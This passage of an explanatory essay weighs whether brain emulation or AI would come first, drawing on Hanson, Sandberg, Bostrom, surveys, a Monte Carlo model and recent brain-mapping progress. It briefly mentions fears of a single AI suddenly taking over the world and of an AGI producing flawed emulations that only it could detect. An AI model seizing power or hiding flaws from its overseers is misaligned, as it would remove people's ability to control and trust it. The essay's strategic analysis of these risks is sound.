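| The push also makes AI arrive sooner and less safely | 12% | 20% | 13.5% | 14.28% |

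The push helps only in the 2% of cases where it changes the order, and there it adds only 6 percentage points to the chance of success. The side effects apply in the 88% of cases where AI still comes first. With these numbers, a drop of about 0.14 percentage points in *a* would cancel the benefit.

### The case for hurrying

This calculation assumes that an earlier emulation is no safer than a later one, and Sandberg and Shulman had given a reason to doubt that. In October 2010 they gave a joint talk, mainly about AI, on how the date of a breakthrough affects what follows. Sandberg summarised it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software is easy to develop, the first human-level AI will arrive when computers are only just good enough to run it. There will be little spare hardware for extra copies, so growth will depend on how fast people can build more computers. If the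 software is hard to develop, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing insight, and once they find it they can immediately run many copies or a much faster version. Sandberg called this spare capacity a hardware overhang.

Emulation could arrive just as suddenly, as Hanson warned in 1994. Suppose affordable computers become powerful enough to run an emulation, but the neuroscience takes another 20 years. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the money that would have paid for one emulation at the start will pay for about a thousand by then.

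Sandberg therefore suggested speeding up emulation, through work on scanning and the relevant neuroscience, as one response to the danger of a late and sudden AI breakthrough. This could fail, because a long delay in the neuroscience would create the same overhang for emulations. Sandberg also recognised that emulation might produce insights that help AI, but he considered that relatively good in this scenario, since the AI would arrive while hardware still limited it. SIAI's workshop treated the same side effect, earlier AI, as a drawback.

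In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people might then be among the first emulations. Much would depend on computer security. Emulation is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if thieves can easily take over other people's processors. It looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their machines, and open research would then make it safer.

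In the formula, a gentler arrival means a higher w. W would have to rise from 20% to about 22.7% for the push in the table's last row to break even. That rise of about 2.7 points is possible, but it is much larger than the half-point fall in a that it has to offset, because emulations come first in only 12% of cases.

Hanson still favoured hurrying emulations, and gave further reasons in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011). He argued that emulations would make civilisation richer and better able to survive a biological disaster, and he expected most emulations to have lives worth living. His strongest argument was that the change would be least disruptive if computing power were the last part of the technology to mature, and most disruptive if models of brain cells were. He therefore wanted to speed up cell modelling most and scanning somewhat less, and perhaps to slow down computing.

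This is almost the reverse of what follows from the spillover argument, since cell models are probably the part most useful to neuromorphic AI. Hanson could accept that risk because he thought a single AI was unlikely to take over the world suddenly. Someone who shares SIAI's fear of such a takeover has much less reason to follow his advice.

Armstrong said FHI's researchers had conflicting opinions but a weak consensus in favour of emulation, while SIAI had a weak consensus against it. He thought a successful emulation would make Friendly AI tremendously easier. For example, designers could tell an AI to do whatever a particular emulation would advise after thinking for a thousand subjective years. But FHI's position soon seemed to change. By May 2014, its project manager Andrew Snyder-Beattie was describing a widespread consensus there for slowing all AI research, and a view that emulations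 could be less safe than mathematically designed AI.

Bostrom's book came out the same year. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, the case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who doubts that people can solve the problem of controlling AI, and who worries less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world with many competing powers. It is also stronger for someone who cares mainly about people alive now, since they may die before slower progress can save them. Timing matters too. The case is stronger if emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, because a modest push could change which comes first. If AI is likely to arrive decades earlier, the same push would hardly change the order, but it could still make AI arrive sooner.

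## Which would come first: the forecasts and the record

Around 2010, hardly anyone claimed to know how far apart emulation and AI would arrive. In an online discussion of SIAI's visiting fellowships, someone who had attended the 2009 workshop argued that emulation and de novo AI depend on partly different kinds of progress, so each needs its own range of dates. The range for AI was wider, so AI had a substantial chance of arriving before emulation and also of arriving after it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if emulation were equally likely to arrive in any year from 2050 to 2080, and AI in any year from 2020 to 2120, AI would have a 45% chance of coming first.

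Hanson had more reason to expect emulations first, because he assumed in his 1994 essay that designing intelligence is extremely hard. Critics in the fellowship discussion thought AI was far more likely to come first. They argued mainly that a computer able to run a human emulation could also run a vast number of AI experiments that earlier researchers lacked the computing power to try. Someone with such a computer but no usable brain scan could still test designs until one worked. The critics also expected AI designers to benefit from the neuroscience behind emulation long before anyone had copied a whole brain.

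Trial and error can require an impractical amount of computation, though. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's book, summarises a rough calculation that evolving human-level intelligence inside a computer would take too much computation to be feasible for about a century, unless someone made the process more efficient. One participant replied that gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, already avoids much of the waste. Evolution tries random changes and keeps those that help, while gradient descent calculates how each adjustable value in a network should change to reduce its errors, then changes them all together. The participant thought this alone might reduce the computation needed for the search by a factor of ten billion.

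Someone else sketched how emulation might still come first. Suppose a project emulates a small mammal's one-gram brain at a thousandth of normal speed. A human emulation at normal speed would need about a million times as much computing power, but the demonstration might persuade armed forces to spend billions. If programmers could then make the software much more efficient, human emulation might be only a few years away. Otherwise, the project would have to wait about two decades for better computers, and AI researchers would have plenty of time to use the neuroscience. Even two decades is optimistic, because a millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, so computing power would have to double every year.

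### Two polls and a model

In January 2011, FHI polled people at one of its conferences on what the first human-level machine intelligence would be like. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 32 answers: 8 for an emulation, 12 for something substantially inspired by biology and 12 for something completely artificial. The sample is too small to distinguish this from an even split. Still, three quarters of a group that took emulation seriously expected something else to come first.

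The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that 29% of respondents named whole brain emulation as an approach that might contribute most to machines able to do most human jobs. The figure was 46% among people who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford, and zero among 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

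None of the 29 authors chose emulation. If one in ten such authors had favoured it, a random sample of that size would have included none of them only about 5% of the time. But respondents could choose several approaches and were not asked which would succeed first. Someone might have chosen emulation because research on it would help other kinds of AI. FHI had also hosted the Oxford conferences, so the people there had probably heard more about emulation than most AI researchers.

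The often-quoted date of 2064 for emulation comes from neither poll. It is the median result of a computer model that Sandberg (2014) describes in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Sandberg assumed that emulation needs affordable hardware, a scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model. It arrives when the last of these does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

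The program drew these dates at random 100,000 times. For hardware, it varied the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of cells, and set a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It extended the historical growth of computing power but made it eventually level off. Serious work on scanning would start within the next 30 years and typically take another ten. The time needed for neuroscience varied much more widely, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

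Half of the successful runs produced an emulation before 2064, the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% did so before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became good enough. If those runs are included, the median date falls between 2064 and 2080. An older set of hardware data gave an earlier median, 2059, but 51% of those runs never produced an emulation. Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely personal guesses.

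Even so, the figures suggested that AI would come first. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll typically gave 2040 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing most human jobs, more than two decades before Sandberg's median date for emulation. The comparison is rough because the poll counted any kind of machine, including emulations, and answers varied widely.

### AI without a brain scan

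AI companies then made rapid progress without copying anyone's brain. A language model starts as an artificial neural network with random settings. Its developers use gradient descent to train it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then train it further with rewards for good answers and completed tasks. It can learn contract law and thousands of other subjects this way because people have written so much about them. By late 2026, the best models could write large programs, prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades and work on long tasks with little supervision.

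Forecast dates for AGI moved closer as AI models improved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, reviews several kinds of forecast. Prediction markets and models of computing trends centred on the 2030s. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. According to the report, changing a question's wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so the general movement is better evidence than any one date.

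### How much of a brain anyone can copy

Brain emulation has progressed too, on a much smaller scale. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. The table combines the report's findings with figures from the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the wiring | Models |
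|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete | Reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Cover nearly the whole brain and reproduce some known circuit activity |
| Mouse | 70 million | Part of the visual cortex | Cover certain regions, including a column of 230,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | No whole brain | Approach human scale, with simplified neurons and nobody's actual wiring |

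Researchers have also scanned the whole brains of several young zebrafish in enough detail to show synapses, and are correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons. In another project, which Liz Dueweke described for the Allen Institute, a team simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of one particular mouse.

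None of these models is a faithful emulation of an animal. The minimum standard in the State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025) requires a model to include at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish cell types and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model could meet this standard and still predict the animal's behaviour badly.

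The worm is the clearest reason to doubt that a wiring map is most of the work. Biologists have had its map for four decades, yet The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposes the worm as the test bed for "a first actual attempt" at modelling a whole brain from the bottom up. This is partly because the map leaves out many of the ways neurons affect each other. At a 2023 workshop, the researcher Barry Bentley reported that synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. Some of the other correlations may come from indirect connections, but Bentley also pointed to chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

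Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing information. Microscopes can now follow activity in nearly all of a young zebrafish's brain, or in about a million neurons of a mouse's cortex, but they do not capture every firing. No experiment has yet done so for nearly every neuron in any animal's brain. The announcement *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* calls it plausible that researchers will manage this within a few years for brains with fewer than a million neurons.

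A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Mapping a zebrafish neuron costs roughly $100, down from about $16,500 for a worm neuron in the original map. At $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to roughly $100 billion. Researchers would then need a way to infer from the map how each cell and synapse behaves, since they could not record them all. They would also need to know which other details matter, such as hormones and the glial cells that surround neurons.

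According to the Allen Institute, scientists think full emulations of a fly and a young zebrafish could take three to eight years, and a human emulation probably a few decades. Their estimate for humans is close to Sandberg's from 2014, while many AGI forecasts now give much earlier dates than they used to.

### Is there a consensus?

Most people who compare the two routes now seem to expect AI first, though few surveys cover the question directly. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, in February and March 2025 about computers capable of subjective experience. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first system with that capacity to be AI based on machine learning. This suggests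 they expected emulation to arrive considerably later.

The survey was about consciousness, so a respondent could expect conscious AI before emulation without having a firm view about AGI. 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, but this is weak evidence about which route would come first, because a conscious human emulation would be both a digital mind and an AGI. Caviola and Saad recruited partly from groups that study digital minds, and warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think such minds are likely or important. Such people would at least know about emulation, which makes their expectation that machine learning would come first stronger evidence.

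The views of the people in the original debate are less clear. Hanson told the 2023 workshop that an age of emulations could begin in the next century, which leaves plenty of time for AI to come first. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome disagreed most clearly about dates, and discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million, about a thousandth of the later projection for a human map. No later statement by Shulman, Salamon, Yudkowsky or MIRI comparing the likely dates has been found, so they should not be counted towards a consensus.

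### Emulation as an emergency measure

Hanson and McIntyre spoke at a workshop near Oxford in May 2023, to which the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, had invited about thirty researchers. The institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) explains why short AI timelines had revived interest in emulation, a technology slower to develop. Earlier discussions had assumed that emulation was far off and that the date of AGI was very uncertain. Once many people expected AGI soon and feared that nobody could control it, some asked whether a large effort could produce emulations in time to help. This would work only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can speed up emulation a great deal, and the effort does not create serious new dangers.

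The first two conditions are in tension, because the sooner someone expects AGI, the more urgent emulation looks and the less time there is to develop it. One speaker, Lisa Thiergart, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Five years would leave little time even for the fly and zebrafish projects, let alone a human one. The field was also far from a crash programme. The prizes for the best project proposals were $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

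Foresight held another workshop in Berkeley in May 2024, which 60 experts attended, according to Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* (2024). Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) describes the aim as finding approaches that could advance safely and "soon enough to matter". The workshop also covered brain-computer interfaces, which connect living brains to computers. The next year, Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025) presented AI as a source of new methods for neuroscience as well as a reason for urgency.

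AI already does much of the tracing of neurons through brain images, which is a large part of why brain maps have become cheaper. At the 2023 workshop, David Dalrymple suggested using AI to estimate cell properties that a scan cannot show directly. Another group proposed a $10 million project to record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, train an artificial network to behave like that mouse, and compare the network with a scan of the mouse's brain. If tools like these speed up emulation enough, emulations could still arrive before AGI.

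AGI could also arrive first and then do the neuroscience. Sandberg's model has no separate allowance for this, so 2064 could be much too late. But emulations built this way could not supervise the AGI that built them while people were still learning to control it. People would also have to trust that AGI to make faithful copies. A flawed emulation of the contract lawyer might look convincing for a long time, and perhaps only the AGI could find the flaw.

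### How the old predictions have fared

The view that AI might come either before or after emulation has held up, though it ruled out very little. The more useful part was its warning that if AI proved easier, people would have less time to prepare and research on AI's risks would be especially valuable.

Hanson's premise has held up poorly, because developers of language models did not have to work out the design of intelligence piece by piece. A general training method produced much of it. Hanson could still be right about the order if AI stalls short of AGI for several decades, but recent progress gives little reason to expect that. The critics were right about the direction of events and largely right about the mechanism. Cheap computing did make AI experiments much more productive, although gradient descent made them far more efficient than blind trial and error.

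Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that emulation would be easier to forecast has a mixed record. Mapping costs fell steadily, as expected of an engineering problem. Progress from one animal to the next was less orderly, and researchers mapped the fly before anyone had faithfully emulated the worm. In Sandberg's model, hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of runs and neuroscience in 35%. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the shortage of experimental data a more fundamental limit than hardware, though large simulations still need more memory and faster links between processors. If neuroscience does come last, emulation could arrive with the hardware overhang that Hanson and Sandberg warned about.

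Bostrom and others also expected neuromorphic AI to come before emulation. They were right that emulation would not come first, but today's leading AI draws little on emulation research. Language models might generously be called brain-inspired because they are distantly related to brain models, but Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, points out that they do not process information with the brain's architecture. In the poll by Müller and Bostrom, the most popular answer was cognitive science, at 48%, and 42% chose algorithms from computational neuroscience. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the combination behind language models, each got between 35% and 40%. The feared spillover from emulation research to AI may still happen, but so far AI has helped brain mapping more than the reverse.
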